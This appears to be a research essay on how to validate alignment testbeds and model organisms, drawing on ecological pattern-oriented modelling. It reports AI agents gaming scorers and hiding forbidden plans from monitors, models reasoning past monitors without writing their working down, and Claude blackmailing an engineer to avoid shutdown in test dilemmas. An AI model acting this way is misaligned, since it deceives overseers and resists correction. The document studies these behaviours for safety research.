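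Only the expected-maturity rule reproduced how trout move to different places when the temperature or food supply changes. A fish that maximizes today's survival ignores food, because one day's food has almost no effect on whether it starves that day. A fish that maximizes today's growth looks for food in the same way whether it is healthy or close to starving. Under the expected-maturity rule, a fish with low reserves accepts more danger to get food.

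The test was fair in one important respect, because Railsback and Harvey had calibrated the full model only to match growth and survival in a 75-day field record and had not tuned it to the six patterns.

The counts also show that testing against a single pattern might not have distinguished the three rules. If we leave out the responses to temperature and food, four patterns remain. The growth rule reproduced three of these and the survival rule two, so they must have at least one in common. A modeller who checked only that pattern would have found that all three rules passed.

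### When weak patterns exclude more than a strong one

Suppose a team can build 1,000 versions of a testbed by combining different annotators, noise levels and model sizes, and almost all of them are wrong in some way that matters. Perhaps 5% of the wrong versions would match a strong pattern by luck, and 40% would match a weak one. If the weak patterns are independent, the share of wrong versions that match all of them is the product of the shares that match each one.

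| Patterns the testbed must match | Wrong versions that pass | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One strong pattern | 5% | 50 |
| One weak pattern | 40% | 400 |
| Three weak patterns | 6.4% | 64 |
| Four weak patterns | 2.6% | 26 |
| Five weak patterns | 1.0% | 10 |

Four weak patterns therefore rule out more versions than the strong one. This is useful in alignment research because measuring the target precisely can take as many resources as the experiment the testbed was supposed to replace. Rough facts may already be available from earlier projects.

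The advantage disappears quickly if the patterns are related. If three of the five weak patterns always pass or fail together, they count as one, and 64 wrong versions remain instead of 10. Even a slight connection does damage. Suppose the five patterns are independent for nine versions in ten, but for the tenth, one hidden feature of the testbed decides all five at once. The correlation between any two patterns is then only 0.1, yet the share of wrong versions that pass is

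0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4⁵ = 4.9%

This leaves 49 versions, so five slightly correlated weak patterns do no better than one strong pattern. A team gains more from a pattern of a different kind than from another of the same kind, which is a good reason to look for patterns at different scales.

Adding patterns also makes a team more likely to reject a good testbed. A good testbed can miss a pattern by chance, because the observations are noisy or the team's tolerance is too narrow. If the patterns are independent and the testbed matches each one 95% of the time, it will match all of five patterns 77% of the time and all of ten patterns 60% of the time. A team that rejects a testbed after a single miss should therefore use wide tolerances or few patterns.

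Even five independent patterns leave about ten wrong versions of the simulator that the team can't tell from a right one. Under the standard that the anonymous referee suggested to Windrum and colleagues, the team doesn't need to tell them apart as long as the same training method performs best in every version that passed. Testing against several patterns makes this standard easier to meet because fewer versions pass.

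### Patterns that an alignment testbed could match

The table is a proposal for applying the idea to testbeds for training methods. No alignment group has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether testbeds that match all five patterns rank methods better than those that match one or two.

| Scale | Pattern | What the testbed should reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | Disagreement among raters | How often people disagree, and about which pairs of answers |
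| One training run | Course of overoptimization | Roughly when true quality peaks and how fast it then falls |
| One training run | Side effects on ability | Which methods make a model worse at other tasks or too ready to refuse |
| Several methods | Known successes and failures | Which methods won and lost in earlier comparisons in the target setting |
| Several models | Change with model size | Whether a method's advantage grows or shrinks as models get larger |

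Matching the overall rate at which raters disagree is weak evidence for a simulator, because a programmer can match it by reversing labels at random. Random reversal affects pairs with an obviously better response as often as close pairs. If people mostly disagree about close pairs, the simulator will have too much disagreement on the obvious ones, and a reward model trained on its labels may make different errors from one trained on human labels.

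Overoptimization is a stronger test if the testbed has to reproduce its timing for several methods, not just its existence. It is a much weaker test if the team already used it for calibration, as AlpacaFarm did when choosing the amount of noise. Overoptimization is also related to disagreement, since more noise in AlpacaFarm's labels produced more overoptimization. Checking both therefore provides somewhat less evidence than checking two unrelated patterns.

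Known successes and failures are closest to what the team wants to know. In the earlier invented example, simulated judges gave weight w to length and 1 − w to the number of facts, and method P beat method Q only if w was above 0.4. No number of ordinary answers could settle which method was better. Suppose the team finds an old comparison in which people preferred 300-word answers with four facts to 500-word answers with three. With length measured in hundreds of words, these answers score 4 − w and 3 + 2w, so the simulated judges share people's preference only if w is below one third. Every simulator that reproduces the old result therefore ranks Q above P.

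Past methods that failed are at least as useful in this test as those that worked, because a simulator that makes every method look good would pass a test that included only successes. Teams will probably have to search their own records for failures, since researchers are less likely to publish them. Because this pattern is so close to the choice of training method, it is the one most worth keeping out of calibration.

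### Methods selected on a single benchmark

The closest evidence on how many tests a team needs comes from the experiment in which AI agents invented training methods. The agents normally tried to improve three to five benchmark scores at once. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also reports results for agents that had only one score to improve.

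They began with prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document or web page it was only supposed to process. One team of agents worked on a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents had not seen, the same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap. The negative figure means that training made the model worse on that benchmark.

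The usual scoring would have revealed this if all three benchmarks had counted. It takes the geometric mean across benchmarks (the nth root of the product of n scores), so a method that fails to improve on even one of them scores zero, as this winner would have. An ordinary average would have given it 20.3%, which looks respectable even though the method works on only one of the three benchmarks.

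The researchers then repeated the test on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into helping with a harmful request. Three teams of eight agents each worked on the same small model, Phi-4-mini, and differed only in the benchmark that scored them. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that the team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. Each winning method improved on one of these benchmarks and got worse on the other two.

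These benchmarks, which all measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, stopped being interchangeable once agents had searched through hundreds of methods for high scores on one of them. Someone choosing among ordinary models might reasonably treat them as interchangeable, but a team that is going to select hard on one test can't rely on that test's correlation with another if it measured the correlation on ordinary methods.

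The jailbreak experiment also shows why side effects are worth checking. A model can score well on a refusal benchmark by refusing everything, so the researchers rejected any method that left the model complying with less than 58% of harmless requests. In the worst case, it complied with only 6%. Without this check, the leaderboard would have favoured the rejected methods, which closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods.

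Results were much better with several benchmarks. The top method for each of the ten alignment failures in the main experiment beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The comparison is imperfect because the main experiment used smaller teams and different unseen benchmarks, and the prompt-injection test was a single run. Still, the single-benchmark winners failed in all four cases, and the researchers advise using as many benchmarks as possible.

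Using more benchmarks did not necessarily make the top of the leaderboard reliable. For two alignment failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the multi-benchmark leaderboard 100 times each with Petri, which puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. Lower scores indicate safer behavior.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
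| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard brought almost all the improvement. For deception, the winner did no better than the method in the middle. The leaderboard identified poor methods well, but a team might have done about as well in the audit by picking any method from the upper half as by picking the winner. The researchers treat this as an open question, since they audited only four methods for each failure. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything relevant to the audit, the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn, or the audit score may still have been improving too slowly to detect.

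All these experiments tested criteria for selecting a method, which is related to validating a simulator but not the same. In pattern-oriented modelling, the patterns are facts about the target, and modellers reject a simulator that fails to reproduce them. Here the benchmarks were goals, and the agents rejected methods that failed to reach them. Each comparison also used one small model and about half an hour of training, so it could not show whether a method would help a larger model. Chen and colleagues checked that separately by trying the methods they had selected on several benchmarks on larger models, where the gains held. The same reasoning still applies to simulators, because some candidates of either kind will pass any single test for a reason unrelated to what the team cares about, and a different kind of test can expose them.

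### Training on cases close to the test

Anthropic had a similar problem with some of its Claude models, which misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

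The first training dataset had about 10,000 invented dilemmas that closely resembled the test, and the AI behaved well in all of them. Training worked better when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. In another dataset, which was much less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

| Training data | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
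|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets do equally well on this test, but the advice needs far fewer resources. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misalignment on the audit's separate measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. In ecological terms, they had calibrated the model on the pattern, so they could no longer use that pattern to test it.

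The behavior of the released models fits this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether improvements survive later training, which would be useful to add to the proposed list of patterns. They trained some versions of a smaller model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, then put all the versions through reinforcement learning. The versions that had seen the documents kept their advantage. If a testbed scores a method immediately after applying it, researchers cannot tell whether the next stage of training will erase the improvement. Chen and colleagues say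 they did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Checking that a model organism is otherwise normal

*How to train your model organism* comes closest to pattern-oriented validation among the work on model organisms. It argues that researchers usually check only whether the planted flaw is there, even though planting it can damage the rest of the model. In one example, two organisms with a false belief about baking cakes both show the belief about 71% of the time, but one answers ordinary questions normally while the other repeats itself.

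The paper proposes three criteria. The organism should show the flaw reliably, and a flaw meant to have a trigger should appear only with that trigger. The organism should keep the general knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from. Its output should also look natural, which the paper measures in two ways. One is whether a language model can distinguish the organism's written reasoning from the original model's, which it should do no better than chance. The other is whether the organism's internal activity on unrelated text contains obvious traces of the flaw.

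A table in the paper lists what 11 earlier studies measured. The counts here summarize it.

| Property | Studies that reported it | Studies that covered it partly |
|---|---|---|
| How often the flaw appears | 11 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 4 | 0 |
| Conversational ability | 0 | 4 |
| Natural written reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| Natural internal activity | 1 | 2 |

Three of the 11 studies reported only how often the flaw appears. One of them was *The Model Organism Lottery*, and the new criteria may partly explain why interpretability tools gave such different results on its matched organisms. Across 19 of those organisms, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, worked better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The correlation was 0.61 for conversational ability and 0.58 for natural reasoning.

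The researchers also retrained 80 organisms from another collection. The first versions had learned from examples of the right output, and they scored 0.86 for conversation and 0.47 for natural reasoning, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. Retraining with direct preference optimization raised both scores significantly. The logit lens also improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most.

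In a new set of organisms with medical biases, the direction of the link varied. A related tool revealed more about a planted racial bias when the organism had kept more of its medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a planted gender bias when the organism had kept more of its conversational ability (−0.40). A researcher therefore can't simply measure the damage and correct the tool's score for it, so it's safer to build a less damaged organism.

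One result supports checking several properties together. Earlier researchers had recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to hide traces of the flaw in the organism's internal activity. In the medical organisms, this made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up the style of the added conversations. It was also unnecessary, since their internal activity already looked natural. Someone who followed the advice and checked only internal activity would have missed the harm to the written reasoning.

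Averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model worked better. For one organism with an age bias, giving the organism an 80% share of the average kept the bias at full strength and restored some of the lost abilities. With a share of 60% or less, the bias fell below the level the researchers required.

These results are correlations about tools for finding flaws. They don't show that a less damaged organism gives a better ranking of training methods, although a model that can barely hold a conversation seems likely to respond unusually to further training. The criteria are also valid only if a realistic flawed model resembles the original in everything except the flaw. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might differ from its earlier self in many other ways, and an organism that is perfectly natural by these criteria would then imitate it poorly.

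### Patterns chosen to flatter the simulator

A team that wants its testbed to pass can look for patterns the testbed already matches. Suppose a wrong testbed has a 40% chance of matching any one weak pattern, independently of the others. It then has a 1% chance of matching all of five patterns chosen in advance. But if the team tries twelve patterns and reports five that matched, the chance of finding at least five is 56%, and the published result would look the same.

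This can happen without intent to deceive. Gallagher and colleagues point out that the choice of patterns is subjective, and that modellers tend to use the data and methods they know. In the trout study, Railsback had helped propose the winning rule three years earlier, and he and Harvey also chose the six patterns. They may have chosen well, but a supporter of another rule might have picked different ones.

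As with the required accuracy, the team should fix the patterns and tolerances before running the testbed and report all of them afterwards. It would also help to let someone who doubts the testbed choose some of the patterns. This could be a researcher whose preferred method the testbed ranks low, since they would have a good reason to look for facts it gets wrong.

When a simulator fails to reproduce a pattern, either the simulator or the data may be at fault. In *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*, Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002) tested the trout model on whole populations. The model reproduced several patterns, but not the differences between age groups in how much trout numbers vary. The researchers suggested that the streams may have differed, that predators may kill more erratically than the model assumes, or that the field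 study may have estimated the ages of the fish badly. Their analysis also indicated that some patterns were less general than field studies had suggested. A testbed can likewise fail to reproduce a pattern because the pattern is wrong, especially if it comes from one small experiment with people. But a team that explains away every failure is no longer testing its simulator, so it should check the suspected error in the data before dismissing the result.

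Pattern-oriented modelling is far from universal even in ecology. Gallagher and colleagues searched the literature in June 2020 and found that explicit use of it had hardly grown in a decade, while agent-based modelling had grown rapidly. In their experience, modellers often struggle to find suitable patterns and are unsure how to use them. Alignment researchers have fewer observations of their target, so they will probably have more difficulty.

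### Whether today's patterns apply to future models

Matching patterns from today's models may be only weak evidence that a simulator will be accurate for future models. Ecologists have a similar concern, because they want to predict how populations will respond to a climate that nobody has observed. They therefore represent the mechanism as well as the outcome, and test it on patterns that involve change. The trout study supports this approach, because the two patterns that only the best rule could reproduce were both responses to changing conditions.

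This makes trends more useful than single results for validating a testbed. Correctly predicting how a method's advantage changes across models of one, seven and 70 billion parameters is a harder test than matching one result at seven billion. Teams could also check whether the testbed predicts what happens when they change the base model, the raters or the difficulty of the questions. Even a correctly predicted trend may not continue, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how their own methods scale.

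Trends don't help with behaviour that has not yet appeared. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a model to forecast such failures, using what was known about one generation of models to predict the failures of the next. The forecaster's accuracy could be measured on past generations. It could give a team new patterns to test before the large run, but it would learn only from failures that someone eventually noticed.

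## What happened when methods chosen in testbeds were tried on larger models

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in April and August 2026, took training methods that AI agents had found on small models and tried them on larger ones. The April method had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4, but the August methods kept their advantage for all ten of the alignment failures they were meant to fix. Neither study measured rank fidelity directly, because neither tested the methods that had done worse on small models at the larger size, but some of their side experiments give indirect evidence about it.

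### A weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used the testbed in which a weak model supervises a strong one. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to judge which of two chat answers people preferred. With models this small, each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

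The researchers next applied two of the agents' leading methods to judging maths answers and computer code, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made performance on code worse. The best method therefore stayed ahead of the second-best on both new tasks, although this would happen by chance one time in four.

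Those tests still used small models. Wen and colleagues then tried one method at full scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers are more helpful. Their best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary and the paper differ on which method was tried. The summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, while the paper describes it as one of the best and identifies it as a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78. Another method in the paper reached 0.93, and the highest PGR was 0.97. The paper is more reliable on this point because it names the method and explains how it works, so the trial almost certainly did not test the highest-scoring method.

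The method corrects the weak teacher's labels before training on them. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders, and estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example. Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers answer A, but the strong model gives answer B a 90% chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then

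0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%

and the label changes to B. If the strong model gives B only a 55% chance, the same calculation gives A 66%, and the label stays as it was. Wen and colleagues think something like this happened in the trial, because the large model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They suspect that they asked it badly. They made it choose A or B in a single token, and did not try letting it reason first.

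The failure on code looks similar, because the method used there also relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code than for maths. A team could check for this problem before paying for a large run by measuring how good the larger model's untrained predictions are. The method that reached 0.93 might have avoided the problem because it starts from the strong model's internal activity instead of the choices it outputs, but Wen and colleagues tried only one method on Sonnet 4.

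A single trial like this is some evidence about whether high testbed scores carry over to large models. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that 80% of the leading methods would help a large model and that only 20% would. After one failure, they should favour the pessimistic view by four to one. But the trial is no evidence about whether the testbed ranked the methods correctly, because no other method was tried. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once. And a gain within the noise may still be real if the evaluation was too imprecise to detect it.

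Conversely, some methods that failed in the testbed might work on more capable models. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models because those models lack the ability to use them.

### Ten alignment failures and models up to 4.7 times larger

The August study by Chen and colleagues gave each of the ten alignment failures to a team of five agents for up to 48 hours. The target models had between two and seven billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers then tried one leading method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the method kept its gain over the untrained model every time.

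These larger models were still fairly small, since the largest target combined with the largest increase would give about 33 billion parameters. The gains also appeared, with few exceptions, in Petri's simulated conversations of one, three and five turns. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores, because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to carry over but had not used Petri to choose anything. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the conversations, and the agents that invented the methods ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Models from the same family may overlook the same things.

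Several things could explain why these methods carried over and the April one did not. About three quarters of the methods in the August study built their training data partly from the target model's own answers, so moving to a larger model meant generating new data to suit it. The agents also had to improve several benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues had deliberately picked small models with plenty of room for improvement. The increase in model size was probably smaller than in the April study. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

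It is less clear whether the best method on the leaderboard was better than the others, since methods from the middle of two leaderboards did about as well as the winners in the audits. For deception, each audit score has a margin of error of about 0.6, so the winner could be anywhere from 0.65 points safer than the middle method to 1.1 points less safe. The method near the bottom was significantly less safe than the untrained model, even though it had improved scores on every benchmark the agents were optimizing.

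In another side experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the winning methods with each other. For sycophancy and power seeking, they repeated the search but let the agents train only methods that a language model judged sufficiently surprising.

| Failure | Benchmark score of the restricted search's winner | Safety in the Petri audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Higher than the original winner's | Worse than the original winner, and barely better than no training |
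| Power seeking | About the same | Much better than the original winner |

Someone relying on the benchmarks would have chosen the wrong method for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer either method for power seeking. Each result comes from one search, so it may be partly due to chance. The benchmarks and the audit disagreed about the same small models, which suggests that a ranking can fail even when the model size stays the same.

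A developer who needs a model to follow instructions might also prefer a method lower on the leaderboard because of side effects. All ten reported methods lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions, and for five failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods passed the researchers' check for lost abilities because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

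### Searching on the large model itself

The August study also reports a result on a leading model, but it isn't an example of successful transfer. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, while the released Opus 4.8 reached 72%.

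In this experiment, Sonnet 5 tried every candidate method on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint and kept the one that scored best there. The experiment didn't transfer a method from a small model to a large one, so it can't show whether a ranking made on a two-billion-parameter model would have held on the larger one. The 65% is probably also slightly inflated, because it was the best of many attempts and Sonnet 5 was now trying to raise the score on Petri, which had been the independent test in the main experiment.

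The experiment suggests an alternative to testbeds. If a few thousand examples are enough, a developer may be able to afford 50 trials on the large model and skip the small one. Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using 12 agents with eight processors each. Each search had about 16,000 processor-hours available, compared with the 75 hours needed to train 150 methods on a small model for half an hour each. Most teams could not pay for a search that large, so they would still depend on rankings from a small model.

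### How automated search strains a simulator

In the April study, the agents found defects in the testbed that none of the researchers had predicted. Besides the trick of always choosing the most common maths answer, they found a shortcut in the coding data. The researchers had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would give away the correct ones. An agent learned to group the programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually right. On the same task, agents ran the programs against tests of their own, which gave them the answers without using the weak teacher or the strong student.

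The scoring system leaked answers too. An agent could change its prediction for one example, resubmit everything and see whether the score rose. If it did, the new prediction was correct. Agents used this to get the answers to the five examples they were least sure about. Some also trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that set the random parts of a run), kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

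The usual defences did little to stop these exploits. Wen and colleagues had included test data from a different source or difficulty level, but methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on this test data, presumably because it contained the same patterns. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

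Chen and colleagues designed the August testbed to be harder to exploit. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they never saw the test examples. A monitor had to approve their code before training. After each run, another monitor checked the full record of the agents' work for cheating. It confirmed attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%).

| Type of attempt | Number of the 39 cases |
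|---|---|
| Running the same model again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Writing training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer | 8 |

Some of the 39 cases belong to more than one type. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became one of the study's reported methods.

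This is reassuring about deliberate cheating, but a method can obey every rule and still score well because of a defect in the benchmark. The winners of the single-benchmark searches, for example, failed on other tests of the same problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such errors become harder to find when agents learn from human approval. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those left are mostly ones that reviewers miss. This can happen even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

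The count of 39 also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. This may not last, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, one of their results was that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An agent that can reason this much without writing could plan a shortcut and leave little for a monitor to read.

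### Models that recognize the test

Models that notice they are in a simulation are a further problem for testbeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure measures only how often the model had the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) argues that developers should also report how often the thought changed what the model did. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring this. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether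 those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

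A model's score is therefore hard to interpret when the model recognises a test, but the ranking of methods does not necessarily change. If suspicion lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour by the same amount for every method, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can mislead if a method teaches a model to behave well mainly when it suspects a test. The percentages in this example are invented.

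| Rate of misbehaviour | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| When the model suspects a test | 4% | 8% |
| When it does not | 20% | 8% |
| In a testbed where it suspects a test 96% of the time | 4.6% | 8% |
| In real use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time | 19.2% | 8% |

The testbed ranks A first, although B is much better in use. Its ranking is correct only if the model suspects a test less than 75% of the time. Separately scoring the cases in which the model suspected nothing would help, but if it suspects a test 96% of the time, these are only one case in 25, and they may be unusual in other ways.

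AISI's figure comes from one of the most capable models, and a model with two billion parameters may be much worse at recognizing tests. If so, Method A's weakness might appear only after the full-scale run. In their searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it would miss a method that makes the model's behaviour depend more on that awareness without increasing the awareness itself.

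Automated researchers may make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Human researchers would probably avoid that mistake, but a model might pick up subtler clues that they would not think to check for.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Tests built from real conversations are harder for models to recognize as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, took conversations between users and an older model, removed the older model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted how often the new answers contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used these rates as forecasts for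 the new model, then measured the same rates in real conversations after its release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

GPT-5.2 mostly took the replayed conversations for real ones. When the researchers asked it to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations.

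Forecasts from replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases where the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it collects from earlier conversations that went wrong, were correct in seven.

Across all kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation may only reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Forecasts from replayed conversations were better than this assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. They were better for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5,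 where forecasts matter most.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software real users had. When the researchers removed such differences from the comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. As with the robots that slid along walls, researchers found the defect only by comparing the simulation with the real thing.

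Tools are harder to replay than conversations, because a model that edits files or searches a network needs realistic responses. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the responses, then asked a judge to pick the real record from a pair. When the simulating model had little information, the judge picked the invented record 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and a read-only network connection.

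Outsiders can do something similar with less accuracy. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in a given category. This figure directly measures how well a simulator ranks its candidates. It is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a team would not want to rely on it for its only full-scale run.

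Checks against real use are hard to replace with more simulation, as an experiment with physical devices shows. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that control lights and other devices in a home. A simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera in the room recorded 42 brief failures, such as a lamp that was still on just after the command to turn it off. A second simulator gave the same result as the first in every case that both covered. Failure rates learned from the camera measurements predicted problems in a setup that the researchers had not yet measured, and did better than a simple baseline in all 11 test sessions.

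In its forecasts, OpenAI compared successive releases, which differ in many ways besides their training method, so the results do not show that replaying conversations can be used to choose between methods. OpenAI also says it built evaluations from incidents with a long-running model, and reports that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. But it had improved the model's alignment training and monitoring in the same period, so it is hard to know how much any one change contributed.

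A team could still use the procedure to compare methods by training a model with each one and replaying the same conversations with every model. Ideally these models would be full size, but testbeds exist to avoid the expense of training them. Replaying conversations is therefore more practical for a final choice between two or three candidates than for sorting through hundreds. It would probably also miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing an example.

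## What must be written down, and what researchers report in practice

OpenAI could trace its worst forecast to a software difference because it had access to both the replay system and the released product. An outsider usually has only a testbed's published description. If that description leaves out the judge's prompt or the number of methods the team tried, the outsider can't rebuild the testbed or tell how far to trust its ranking.

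### The ODD protocol and TRACE

Early agent-based modellers described their models however they liked, often incompletely, and readers did not know where to look for a given detail. In 2006 a group of ecologists proposed a standard format called ODD, for Overview, Design concepts and Details. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version, which has seven elements. The last column of this table applies them to a testbed with simulated judges, a use that ODD's designers did not discuss.

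| Element | What modellers record | In a testbed with simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | What the model is for, and the observed regularities used to evaluate it | Ranking six training methods; quality falls after too much optimization |
| Entities, state variables and scales | What the model contains, what can vary, and the extent of time and space | Judges, reward model, trained model; number of training steps |
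| Process overview and scheduling | Who does what, in what order | Judges label every pair before training starts |
| Design concepts | How the model handles 11 general ideas, such as learning and chance | Which results follow from fixed rules and which arise during training |
| Initialization | The state of the model at the start | The starting checkpoint |
| Input data | Data brought in from outside | The instructions that the models answer |
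| Submodels | Every process in full detail | The judges' prompts, the reward model's training objective, the PPO settings |

The missing rule for ties in the tag model, which changed its published results, would have belonged under Submodels.

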